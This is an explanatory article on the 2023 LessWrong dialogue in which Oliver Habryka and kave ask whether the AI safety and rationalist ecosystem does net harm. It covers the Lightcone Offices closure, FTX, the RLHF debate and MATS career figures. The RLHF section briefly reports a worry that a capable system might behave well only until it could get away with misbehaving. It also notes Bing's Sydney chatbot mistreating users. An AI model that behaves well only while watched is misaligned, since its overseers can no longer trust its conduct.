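# "Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world": the 2023 dialogue between kave and Oliver Habryka

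## The dialogue, its speakers and the closing of the Lightcone Offices

On 15 September 2023 Oliver Habryka and a colleague who writes as kave published a long chat on the internet forum LessWrong, titled *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world*. They discuss whether Habryka should keep building things for a community that he suspects may do more harm than good. The community, which they call "the ecosystem", has no clear boundaries. It consists of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good; the rationalists, who gathered around a few blogs hoping to learn to reason better; and AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Their memberships overlap heavily, and they often share funders, organisations and meeting places.

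LessWrong is one of the ecosystem's oldest meeting places. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, founded the site in 2009, but by 2017 it was failing, and Habryka started a team that year to revive it. In *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021), he explained that the team had changed its name because its work now extended beyond the site. It had written software that helped the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund give away more than $30 million. It had also helped to build two other forums, one for effective altruists and one for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and had run a five-day retreat and opened an office. Habryka wanted the "whole ecosystem" to steer humanity towards a safer future, thought it had already achieved an enormous amount, and invited anyone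 who wanted to build a campus for a thousand people to get in touch. The announcement contains none of the doubts he would voice two years later.

Habryka still runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. kave works at Lightcone. Both helped build a tool for finding dialogue partners, which *New LessWrong feature* (2023) introduced that November. As colleagues at a small organisation, they leave a good deal unexplained in the dialogue.

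Habryka's opening note warns readers that the text is "a chat log between friends" in which he assumes a lot of context and blurts things out more than he usually would in public. The conversation was also a trial of LessWrong's dialogue feature. An ordinary LessWrong post has one author writing for everyone, and anyone can reply below it. In a dialogue, only a few invited people can write, and each can see the other's reply as it is being written and start answering before it is finished. LessWrong opened the feature to all users within a month, and *Announcing Dialogues* (2023) listed this conversation as one of five examples from the roughly ten dialogues so far. In that post, Habryka advised publishing after three or four substantial exchanges and continuing afterwards if people liked it, which may be why one reader who commented on *Navigating an ecosystem* asked for some sign of whether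 the conversation was over.

A single phrase in a chat like this deserves less weight than it would in an essay. It is fairer to judge the speakers by the points they repeat.

### The office in Berkeley

The conversation followed the closing of the Lightcone Offices earlier that year. Lightcone had opened the office in Berkeley, California, in August 2021 for people working on AI risk, effective altruism and rationality. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Habryka and his Lightcone colleague Ben Pace estimated that 500 to 600 people had used it, including guests and people who came only for parties. Over a hundred had more or less permanent access, and FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there.

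The Lightcone Offices cost a little under $1.4 million a year. Rent came to $70,000 a month, food and drink to about $35,000 and contractors to about $5,000, and Lightcone put staff time at roughly $75,000 a year. The rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, because Lightcone had taken space from WeWork to open within three weeks and then spent about a year working out where to move permanently.

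On 26 January 2023, Pace announced on the office's internal chat that the office would close, with 24 March as its last day. The original plan had been to move everyone to the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley property that Lightcone was taking over. Habryka decided on a clean break instead, and Pace agreed.

### Why Habryka closed it

Habryka attributed the closing to a loss of trust in the ecosystem rather than to money. By January 2023, he no longer trusted it enough to go on. He had always thought of the office as a way of "pouring gas into this existing engine", so its value depended on where the ecosystem was heading. If the ecosystem was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, an office that helped its members meet and work faster was among the most valuable things he could build. Otherwise, the office did harm, and making it work better would increase that harm.

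He calls the bad case *net-negative*, meaning that it does more harm than good compared with what would have happened otherwise. An action's *counterfactual effect* is the difference it makes compared with a world in which nobody took it. A project can be admirable in many ways and still have a bad counterfactual effect, so LessWrong could be better than other websites and still leave the world worse off. One commenter on the dialogue thought LessWrong was far ahead of the rest of the internet for general sanity, but conceded that "way ahead" might still be a long way from "actually good".

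Habryka's reasoning is about *expected value*, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, so he did not need to be sure that the ecosystem was harmful. Suppose, as an illustration (Habryka gave no numbers), that a project has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 20 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so on this way of counting it is a mistake even though it will probably turn out well. Habryka similarly assigned "enough probability" to harm that he could not justify the energy and money Lightcone was spending to grow everything around it more or less indiscriminately. In the same message he wrote that in many possible futures, perhaps most, he would return to building up this community with new conviction.

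The most visible event that had shaken his trust was the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major funder of effective altruism. FTX failed in November 2022, leaving customers, investors and lenders more than $11 billion short. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year, and he received a 25-year prison sentence. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, as Neumeister (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*.

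Habryka thought FTX was extreme in scale but fairly typical in its causes, rather than a case of one bad actor, Bankman-Fried, fooling many people in the ecosystem. Among those causes he counted a loose relationship to honesty and a habit of pushing plans through on naive consequentialism, the idea that a good enough forecast of the results excuses the means. That is a serious charge to rest on a general impression, and he said he was not confident about the details. In a comment under the announcement of the dialogue feature, he made a narrower and more believable claim. He wrote that plenty of people had known things about the character of those involved that should have worried others, but the community had no way to share such knowledge, and those who had it had usually been asked to keep it confidential.

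His doubts predated the scandal. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* includes a list of worries that he first wrote down in October 2022, the month before FTX failed. Some concern AI research, and many of the others concern the community's effect on its members. He thought a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make their field look legitimate, and several people he had considered promising now wanted to keep their distance from Berkeley. Influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors, without first leaving a comment to argue the point. The posts covered subjects such as whether OpenAI took alignment seriously and whether to use gene drives against malaria.

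He also criticized his own work. He worried that making LessWrong look respectable had narrowed what people felt able to discuss there, and that the office had formalized a social hierarchy he did not believe in. He had given in to the pressure he felt to keep out interesting people who were slightly awkward, and now thought this was "probably a terrible mistake".

One item on the list is a reason to doubt the others. Habryka suspected that part of his gloom was what people ordinarily feel when their social world becomes more professional and loses what they liked about it, and he noted that people in that position tend to invent fancy reasons for preferring the old ways. He didn't try to work out how much of the list this explained.

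### Ben Pace's reasons

Pace had his own case for closing the offices, and much of it did not depend on the health of the ecosystem. With two sites to look after, he thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in the office, and ideally half, just to keep track of how it was working. He also thought an office was hard to experiment with, because once Lightcone had promised people desks and lunch, it mostly had to leave them alone. The office also committed Lightcone to people it barely knew. Many participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, came for two and a half months, but Pace would have preferred to meet them at a four-day workshop and then invest in the few who stood out.

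Pace had also hoped the members would take an interest in improving each other, but they did not, with some exceptions such as a series of maths talks and the teams working on a research idea called shard theory. Few new projects came out of the office except between people who already had a long history together. He judges whether people have put their hearts into something by whether they make art about it, including songs and in-jokes, and soon after the opening he felt that nobody would make any about the office.

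Pace's other reasons are closer to Habryka's. Newcomers increasingly seemed to want an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people. Someone who worked in the office told him they often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was curious about a piece of research or trying to learn how the rewards worked, because both kinds asked the same questions. Pace also recalled someone who had come to look for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano" (Christiano is a well-known alignment researcher). When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they had in mind, they admitted they knew little about him.

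He also disliked where the resources ended up. He said the main beneficiaries included FTX, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the public career of the philosopher William MacAskill. He thought none of these had been built on the values he cared about. Organisations he respected, including Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had closed or gone without support.

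The office's admission policy shows how this could happen without anybody intending it. Lightcone admitted people whose work its team admired, and also people in good standing with the wider community, for instance because they had funding from a major donor or a widely read body of research. It turned away people who had broken important norms or whom many others would find very off-putting. Pace wrote that good standing had dominated his choices over the final year. Lightcone was therefore handing out its resources largely on other people's judgement while he and Habryka were losing confidence in that judgement.

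Pace found some evidence on the other side. Before the announcement, he interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and thirteen other people for about 45 minutes each. He learned of good effects he had not known about, which made him more hopeful about building this sort of thing in future. People about to lose an office that somebody else pays for have a reason to speak well of it, but these interviews were the closest thing Lightcone reported to a systematic check of what the office had done for its users.

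### The worry that opens the dialogue

Six months after the office closed, Habryka began the dialogue by telling kave that he had a "deep sense" the ecosystem would do a lot to make the world worse, and that he did not know how to relate to it. He expected that he would either add to the harm himself or get drawn into a political fight that would make him miserable.

That sentence contains two problems. One is whether Habryka's impact is positive or negative. He builds infrastructure that other people decide how to use, so if they do harm on balance, his work may too. He compared his position to working for a company whose chief executive is gullible. He would have liked to ignore the ecosystem and act on the world directly, but too much of what he was building depended on it. kave was less troubled by this and wanted to defend the option of ignoring the ecosystem and building something good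 anyway. kave feared that Habryka would spend his time flinching from one possible disaster to the next and never get anything useful done.

The other problem is how far Habryka can rely on his own judgement. His remark about political conflict is partly a complaint about an unpleasant life, but later in the conversation he describes a more worrying effect. He expects to come to believe sincerely that some person or group is behaving immorally when they are only being reasonable, and not to notice that pressure from others produced the belief. He thinks the damage would spread until the company he kept determined which research plans looked correct to him and how likely he thought an AI catastrophe was. The concern had practical relevance, as the closing notes of an investigation into Nonlinear, another organisation in the ecosystem, had appeared on LessWrong little more than an hour before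 the dialogue.

Solving one of these problems would not solve the other, since someone certain that the ecosystem did good could still join a campaign against innocent people. But Habryka's doubt about his judgement also makes it harder for him to tell whether the ecosystem is harmful, because he has to use that judgement to decide. He faced this difficulty in 2022, when he suspected that he might simply be alienated.

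In the dialogue, kave and Habryka treat the largest charge against the ecosystem, that it sped up the companies building advanced AI, as background and don't argue for it. They come closest when Habryka says he fears that LessWrong will end up mainly supplying those companies with staff. He made the argument in the post about closing the offices, where he wrote that the community's ideas had helped create the leading AI labs and that its research on training models with human feedback had drawn in investment.

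## Has the AI safety community sped up the AI labs?

In 2022 and 2023 Habryka named three ways in which people worried about AI may have hastened artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They helped found the leading AI companies, developed a training method that turned language models into popular products, and still supply the companies with staff. He thinks hastening AGI is bad because humanity's chances of survival "go up a good amount with more time".

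The people who argued with him disagreed about how much later the same things would have happened without the community. Few of them denied that it had played some part.

### Founding the labs

In a January 2023 message, which he and Pace published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka wrote that alignment ideas, effective altruism and the rationalists had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would have felt better about a world in which none of the three existed, though he was quite uncertain. He was especially uneasy about Anthropic, whose plan he summed up as building powerful AI to have a seat at the table and then being more careful than everyone else. That plan depends on trusting the company's leaders, and he felt only marginally better able to judge their character than that of FTX's leaders.

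Some testimony supports the historical claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about a critic, which would make his testimony less reliable. Lightcone's software had supported Jaan Tallinn's charitable giving, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. But his investment made little difference if someone else would have put up the same money soon afterwards.

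A commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* who had heard part of an earlier argument about this tried to write down its steps. In the commenter's version, worry about AI gave a few companies an early start, and they aimed at general intelligence instead of small commercial gains from narrow tasks. Their ambition made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training a general model, which investors might otherwise have dismissed as science fiction. That spending brought forward the demand for better algorithms and chips.

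The commenter thought that all this had brought forward the start of serious AGI research much more than the arrival of AGI. Demand from video games would still have funded better graphics chips, and as computing got cheaper, more people could have afforded to try a large model, until one of them convinced an investor. The commenter used to tinker with odd AI projects for fun and expected that they would have been one of many people to notice that large models were promising. Latecomers would also have caught up quickly because they would have started with better hardware, so even a ten-year head start would have brought AGI forward by less than four years. The argument fails if progress depended on a long series of insights that each built on the last, since cheaper chips would do little to speed that up. The commenter thought the history of the field looked more like people trying things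 at random on better machines.

One commenter, "very angry about what happened", guessed higher, putting the speed-up at around five years in expectation. Another commenter, apparently Habryka since the reply answers a question put to him, called a decade in expectation "quite extreme" and gave roughly a 3 percent probability that people close to the rationality community had sped things up by more than a decade.

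A member of the LessWrong team was surprised by the five-year figure for the opposite reason, having assumed that people were thinking of ten to forty years. It wasn't obvious to them that five years would be worth the entire history of LessWrong. In 2016 and 2017, when the site was nearly dead, they felt so much pressure that they could barely discuss with anyone whether OpenAI might be bad for the world. They thought that without the people writing on LessWrong, the direct effort on the problem would have been about a hundred times smaller.

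Nobody supported these numbers with a calculation, but the estimate of under 48 months comes with an argument that someone could check against the history of the field. Another commenter listed researchers who would have worked on AI even without LessWrong, including Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis. That counts against the larger figures, though it doesn't show that these researchers would have found funding as early.

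### Training on human ratings

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF appealed to safety researchers because people can often tell a good answer from a bad one, even though nobody knows how to write down human values as a formula.

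Habryka believed that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models. Earlier chatbots were hard to control and prone to saying controversial things. RLHF made them usable, ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and its success drew in investment and set Google and Microsoft racing. Apart from speed, he worried that RLHF would make badly aligned systems look well behaved and so give people a false sense of security.

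Paul Christiano, who had led much of this research at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, posted on 25 January 2023. Lightcone announced the next day that its offices would close, and Habryka's message about the closing links to his own reply to Christiano's post. When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei (now the chief executive of Anthropic), persuaded him that real human ratings would be more compelling. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished a first version for language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and brought the method close to commercial use before leaving at the start of 2021.

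Christiano never expected plain RLHF to be enough. People misjudge what they rate, and a capable system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. He wanted to get the simple version working so researchers could see how it failed and build on it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need many of the same tools. He also thought few people would care about a speculative flaw in a method nobody had yet built.

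As for speed, he argued that RLHF still mattered little to companies' revenue, that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that someone else would have developed RLHF by the time it did matter. He also thought that holding it back would leave people underestimating AI for longer and then catching up more abruptly. He compared that to lobbying for a more painful tax code to turn the public against taxes. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the hundred people who had most accelerated AI, but not the top ten, and had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

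This baffled Habryka, who was reading it two months after the release of ChatGPT. In the comments under Christiano's post, he wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released in 2020. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as about $10 billion of extra investment. He also didn't accept that somebody else would soon have done the work, since no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF except Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which helps his argument.

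He also accused the method's defenders of contradicting themselves. For two years, people working on RLHF had told him it might well not happen without them, and now they were calling it inevitable. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to do it eventually, and that the point of doing it early, before it was worth much commercially, was to start on the next step.

That position is consistent, but the early start was only useful if researchers could take advantage of it. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work had gone badly on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need, so researchers could have waited for RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He found this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. He also thought the better case for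 harm was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models at all, which is close to what Habryka had written in October 2022. Habryka had observed that people worried about AGI were behind a very substantial fraction of the progress towards it, but allowed that the community might just attract clever people open to strange ideas.

Christiano instead attributed ChatGPT's success to its ease of use, its conversational design, and the fact that most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become since 2020. He thought they would have found out by the release of GPT-4 anyway. He pointed to comparisons that showed only modest differences between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with RLHF. But such comparisons mostly measure ordinary performance, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great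 deal about its worst answers.

Habryka soon had an example in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly with users that he called it "economically unviable". An outside commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Habryka offered a bet on what would happen if Microsoft tried to fix it without RLHF. One botched product is weak evidence for either side, especially since neither of them knew in detail how it was trained.

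Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing on how much investment ChatGPT had brought in. Habryka guessed that AI investment in 2023 would total $200–500 billion, that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of that variation depended on how well products did. On those guesses, $50–125 billion depended on products, and ChatGPT had to account for 8 to 20 percent of that to have added $10 billion. Christiano hadn't realized how broadly Habryka was defining investment, and was probably happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent on that definition.

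He estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka said eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending and saw some chance that ChatGPT had changed the race a great deal. He also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Even sixteen weeks is less than a third of a year. If the community brought AGI five years closer, nearly all of that must have had other causes, and the founding of the labs is the obvious candidate.

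### Whether the benefits count too

The argument returned in March 2026 under Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Capacity-building, or field-building, means bringing people, money and institutions into a field instead of doing its research directly. Bergal has a professional stake in the answer because she works on the team that funds capacity-building at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large donor. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

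A commenter wrote that, loosely speaking, earlier field-building had produced DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter thought field-building had probably been strongly net-negative so far if those companies count among its results, but wasn't sure they should.

Habryka's reply was milder than his 2023 messages might suggest. He argued that anyone who traces harms that far has to trace benefits equally far. The same movement produced a group of people with a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, whom others now consult when working out what to do. He thought this might outweigh the harm from the acceleration, but he still found it "pretty plausible" that the total was strongly negative.

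Bergal gave similar reasons and was more confident. She doubted that a slower world would have gained much time for useful improvements, and expected that it would have faced the same risks "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". A slower world has more time by definition, but her claim makes sense if years only help once people know what they are preparing for. Ten quiet years in which hardly anyone thinks about AI risk would then be worth less than five in which governments and researchers are alarmed. The opposing view is that even years of ignorance help, because institutions may improve in the meantime and someone may notice the danger anyway. Counting costs and benefits equally broadly makes the comparison fair, but people can still disagree about how much a year is worth.

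The community's total past effect is also a poor guide to what a donor should fund now. Bergal pointed out that AI already attracts enormous sums from people with no interest in catastrophic risk, so one more training programme can hardly speed it up as much as founding a lab once did. Habryka's main complaint in 2026 was that some field-building undoes the good done by other field-building, and he judges field-building largely by the incentives people face where it sends them.

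### Where the people go

In a comment on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, one of its two authors wrote that "a huge component" of what the offices did was causing people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the dialogue, Habryka feared that LessWrong had the same effect.

In 2023, Bergal's team asked respondents to name the four most important influences on their careers. Of 329 people, 15 named Lightcone and 12 named LessWrong specifically. University groups had 82 mentions, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had 66 and Yudkowsky's writing had 37. Much of that writing is on LessWrong, so the site probably matters more than its own count shows, but it doesn't look like the field's main source of recruits.

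Bergal warned that her team had found respondents partly through field-building organisations, and that respondents knew a funder was asking. A worse problem for Habryka's purposes is that the survey went to people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Some of them worked at AI labs, but a reader whom LessWrong had inspired to do capabilities work (making AI systems more powerful) would probably not have received it. The survey can show that LessWrong wasn't the main influence on people in safety work, but not how many others went into capabilities work.

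Bergal also published nine people's accounts of their careers, chosen to illustrate her case. Two of the nine now work at frontier labs. Neel Nanda found LessWrong as a teenager and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. He spent a year on AI safety internships instead, joined Anthropic and is now at Google DeepMind. Gabriel Wu went from a student AI safety group at Harvard to OpenAI's alignment team. Both came to the labs through safety research, so they count as successes for Bergal, but not for anyone who thinks such people mainly help the labs grow.

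MATS, the training programme whose participants had used the Lightcone Offices, has more direct figures. A commenter under Bergal's post cited its alumni survey, in which 49 percent were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, 29 percent were doing alignment research independently and 1.4 percent were working on capabilities. Leaving out the independent researchers, that is 35 people in safety for each one in capabilities. Someone who called MATS graduates "our alumni" replied with a ratio of only 8 to 1, based on data that follow careers over time.

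Nobody in the thread explained the difference. The 1.4 percent is a share of all the alumni surveyed, while the ratio leaves out everyone who does neither kind of work, but this explains little of the gap. With 49 percent in safety, a ratio of 8 to 1 would still put about 6 percent in capabilities. Most likely, some alumni moved into capabilities work later, and a survey soon after the programme would miss them. If so, the higher figure is more relevant to Habryka's worry.

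The same commenter used invented numbers to argue that even a much worse record would be fine. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS added 500 to each group, there would be 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1.

The programme has also made AI arrive sooner. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers and that dangerous AI was ten years away. With 5 percent more of these researchers, it is about nine and a half years away. Safety researchers now put in roughly 14,300 years of work before it arrives instead of 10,000, which is a clear gain if safety depends on the amount of research people do. But if safety depends on things that take calendar time, such as passing laws, reaching international agreements or doing experiments that have to wait for earlier results, the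 programme has left nearly six months less for them.

The real figures are more favourable to MATS. At 8 to 1, a programme that trained 900 people would add 800 to safety and 100 to capabilities, and on the same assumptions it would speed up AI progress by about five weeks. The person who gave that ratio thought one typical new safety researcher could make up for about a hundred new capabilities researchers, though ten was "not crazy" either. If so, MATS does a great deal of good, but the number of capabilities researchers that one safety researcher offsets is a guess, and most of the conclusion depends on it.

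These sums also assume that safety jobs do nothing to speed up AI. Another commenter on Bergal's post disputed this, arguing that some alignment work advances capabilities by making current systems behave better, without solving the problem for much more powerful ones. This is Habryka's old complaint about RLHF, whose inventors would have been counted as safety researchers. The objection matters more if most safety researchers work for the companies in question. Habryka estimated in 2026 that over half of the field's safety staff, weighted by talent, were at frontier labs.

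## Does strengthening a harmful community make one's own work harmful?

In *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world*, Habryka turned his worry about strengthening people who do harm into an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. His work affects the world mainly by making the ecosystem stronger.
2. The ecosystem is net-negative.
3. So his work has negative expected value, and he should stop.

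He put the conclusion more casually, as "I should just go home or something". He called the ecosystem an *egregore*, a word for a group that acts like an agent with its own aims and that no member controls.

kave had first heard a different argument: the egregore is bad, so Habryka should work on fixing it. Both arguments start from a harmful ecosystem. Fixing it makes sense if Habryka can change how it behaves, and going home makes sense if he can only make it bigger. He expected to have a large effect on the movement's "firepower" and was much less sure that he could steer it. He also thought that he had to keep giving the ecosystem resources to survive in it, so even an attempt at repair would feed the thing he wanted to repair.

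The conclusion also depends on the effects of quitting, which neither of them examined. LessWrong might decay again, as it had by 2017, or pass to someone with fewer doubts. Habryka did consider developing and writing up his own ideas instead, but he wasn't sure Lightcone was well set up for that.

### kave's objections

One reason kave gave for building something good anyway was that a community consists of what its members do. If Habryka made something constructive, others might follow him, and the ecosystem would change. Habryka agreed that he could improve its character in some ways, but he thought he would still affect the world mainly through the ecosystem, and he doubted that his influence on its direction would matter much compared with the resources he supplied.

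kave also thought that the direct effects of good work are "just pretty large", so someone with little influence over a community should try to do something good anyway. Habryka didn't know what that advice meant for someone who builds infrastructure, since the whole point of such work is to trust other people to do something worthwhile with it.

kave then denied that Habryka strengthened people indiscriminately. Habryka influenced LessWrong through his own comments, and he could design features to encourage certain kinds of discussion. He moderated the site and chose posts to promote, which kave considered an especially legitimate way to exercise his taste. He could also recruit writers and reviewers. Habryka accepted the list but thought it missed the dangers he had in mind. None of it would stop LessWrong from mainly supplying staff to AI companies, or have helped anyone notice FTX earlier.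 Nor would it prevent what he feared from CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, though he didn't say what that was.

kave's answer was that the supply of staff was worth worrying about, but that a plan could be good without addressing the other two problems. This seems right. Nobody would reject a new fire station because it won't prevent floods. Habryka gave some ground as well. He thought that clearer explanations of the risk from AI, and easily checked facts about who had contributed what to alignment, were more robustly good and fairly hard to misuse. He feared that he would have to do more than that to attract money and staff, but allowed that he might be wrong and that LessWrong could probably survive without many further compromises.

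### An example with invented numbers

A simple formula separates the things they were arguing about:

total effect = direct effect + (strength added × value per unit of strength)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project does 10 units of good directly and adds 5 units of strength to the ecosystem, and that each unit of strength does 4 units of harm. The total is 10 + 5 × (−4) = −10, so the project does more harm than good, as Habryka feared.

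If kave is right that direct effects are large, the first number is too low. With a direct effect of 25, the total is 25 − 20 = 5. Habryka in effect replies that infrastructure has hardly any direct effect, because its users do whatever good comes of it. That is too strong, because someone can learn from a clear explanation on LessWrong without ever joining anything.

Moderation, site design and recruitment affect who gains strength, so they change the value per unit. If Habryka can favour better people, so that each added unit does only 1 unit of harm, the total is 10 − 5 = 5.

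Leading by example also changes the value per unit, and it reaches people Habryka did nothing to strengthen. In a large community, a small effect on how people behave can therefore matter more than all the resources he adds. Suppose the ecosystem already has 100 units of strength, and his example reduces the harm per unit from 4 to 3.8. The existing units now do 20 less harm and the 5 new ones do 19, so the total is 10 − 19 + 20 = 11, and a 5 percent improvement has made a harmful project good. But if his influence makes everyone 5 percent worse, the total falls to −31. Habryka's regret about making LessWrong respectable was a worry of this kind.

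In his argument, Habryka also treats the average value of the ecosystem as if it were the value of whatever he adds. Suppose that 80 of the 100 units belong to people who do 2.5 units of good each, and 20 to people who do 30 units of harm each. The average is −4, as before. If his project strengthens everyone in proportion, its net value is −10. If all 5 new units go to the first group, its net value is 22.5. Some can still go to the harmful group, since the project breaks even once that group's share falls from 20 percent to just under 14. Part of a bad average may also come from past events, such as the founding of DeepMind, that a new feature on LessWrong would not repeat.

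Habryka's point about FTX is strongest here. Moderators can spot bad posts, but Bankman-Fried did his damage in other ways. If the most harmful people look like the most impressive ones, ordinary moderation and recruitment will hardly change the share of such harmful people in the community, and may even raise it. Someone who can't tell the two groups apart can do little better than judge by the community's average. So the first premise of Habryka's argument depends less on how many tools he has than on whether he can recognise the few people who matter most.

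### Losing control of what he built

The formula also treats the value of each unit as fixed, but Habryka expected it to change after he had strengthened the community. He compared his position to working for a gullible chief executive to illustrate the risk of *co-option*, the capture of a platform or community by people whose aims differ from its founders'. Even if he did his own job well, his impact would turn negative if Yudkowsky endorsed "some crazy person" or the AI companies absorbed the alignment community.

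kave thought that Habryka would still be in a good position if prominent users of LessWrong did things he disliked, because he could criticise them and help others. A moment later kave was less sure. LessWrong would not stay under Habryka's control, and building it did seem "a fair bit like summoning a demon you can't put down". kave suggested that they learn how likely this was from LessWrong's own history rather than from other projects in the ecosystem.

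Habryka saw two remedies. The LessWrong community could learn to weigh evidence about people's character before giving them status and power, or he could build the site so that there was little worth capturing. He thought the existing site met the second condition only if it failed to achieve most of its potential, so the second remedy would mean giving up much of what he wanted LessWrong for.

Judging character has a different drawback, because somebody has to do it. Habryka expected that any system of rewards on LessWrong would have to defer heavily to "the standard people", those the community already regards as authorities. He expected machine-learning researchers to game any measurable standards he used instead. He had some hope of providing judgement himself by commenting on most of the popular posts, but this would take a lot of time. It would also work only as long as his own judgement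 stayed sound, and he wasn't confident that it would.

He also feared that the AI companies would become the centre of alignment research and make it low-status to take part in LessWrong. kave described LessWrong as a place where people try to have a certain kind of conversation with each other, which outsiders sometimes find useful, as they had on AI alignment and perhaps on COVID policy. If outsiders stopped listening, the site would lose influence and most of its value. Capture is a much worse danger when judging whether Habryka's work does harm, because a captured LessWrong would keep its influence and use it badly.

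### Lighthaven and the work after 2023

Habryka did not go home, and Lightcone went on to run Lighthaven, which covers about 30,000 square feet. In early 2025, a reader of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* asked whether Lighthaven was just a more expensive version of the offices.

Lightcone's reply listed several differences between Lighthaven and the offices. Lighthaven charges for most things, which makes people less inclined to flatter whoever runs it. It mostly hosts programmes and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff, far fewer than the offices had. It also holds large events for neighbouring communities. The writer, apparently Habryka, felt good about supporting all of the residents but would have been at least very conflicted about offering the same support to everyone from the offices.

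Lightcone has so few residents that it can choose each of them on its own judgement, which it had largely stopped doing at the offices. Charging is a weaker safeguard because, although it removes a reason for people to please Lightcone, it selects for customers who can pay, and AI companies can pay more than almost anyone.

Lightcone did not become smaller either. It says it hosted more than 35 programmes and large events at Lighthaven in one year, with many thousands of attendees. In Lightcone's fundraising post for 2026, Habryka put Lighthaven's 2025 costs at $3.6 million, including $1 million in mortgage interest. Programmes brought in $3.2 million, and donors covered the rest. The offices had cost less than half as much to run as Lighthaven.

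Lightcone also took on work closer to what Habryka had wished for in 2023, a way to affect the world without going through the ecosystem. It built the website for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how powerful AI might arrive, which had more than nine million views. Habryka claims about 30 percent of the credit for Lightcone. He thinks the story's timelines are too short, and guesses that the attention did good, though "it's certainly not obvious". Lightcone also built websites for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of AI and for a report on reforming the Democratic Party. Most readers of these works never join the ecosystem, so most of the works' effect belongs in the first term of the formula.

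The fundraising post has a more confident tone than the dialogue. Habryka wrote that Lightcone tries to take responsibility for the "end-to-end effectiveness" of the rationality and AI safety communities, and that it had shaped how the world deals with AI, "probably for the better". As evidence of LessWrong's reach, he repeated an earlier claim that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. In 2023 he had counted the community's part in founding such companies as a reason for doubt. The claim is evidence that the influence was large, but it gives donors little evidence of whether it was good.

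Habryka made a stronger case for infrastructure in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for charitable funding. He argued that LessWrong is at least as close to good outcomes as most safety research, even though people often call the research "direct work" and think of LessWrong as support for it. His reason was that a paper has to reach people through some forum before it can change anything. He can also see within weeks how a change to the site affects what people read, while a researcher may publish once every six months to two years. This faster feedback is an advantage, but it mostly measures how many people read something. It can take him as long as a researcher to find out whether the reading did any good.

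But Habryka still had his old doubt. He told Chen, who was about to start a programme for new organisations, that anyone trying to shape AI who doesn't see a substantial chance of making things worse is "probably very wrong". He expected some of the people Chen helped to do harm, which would give them a strong reason to stop the community from keeping track of who had done so.

### Sorting field-building by incentives

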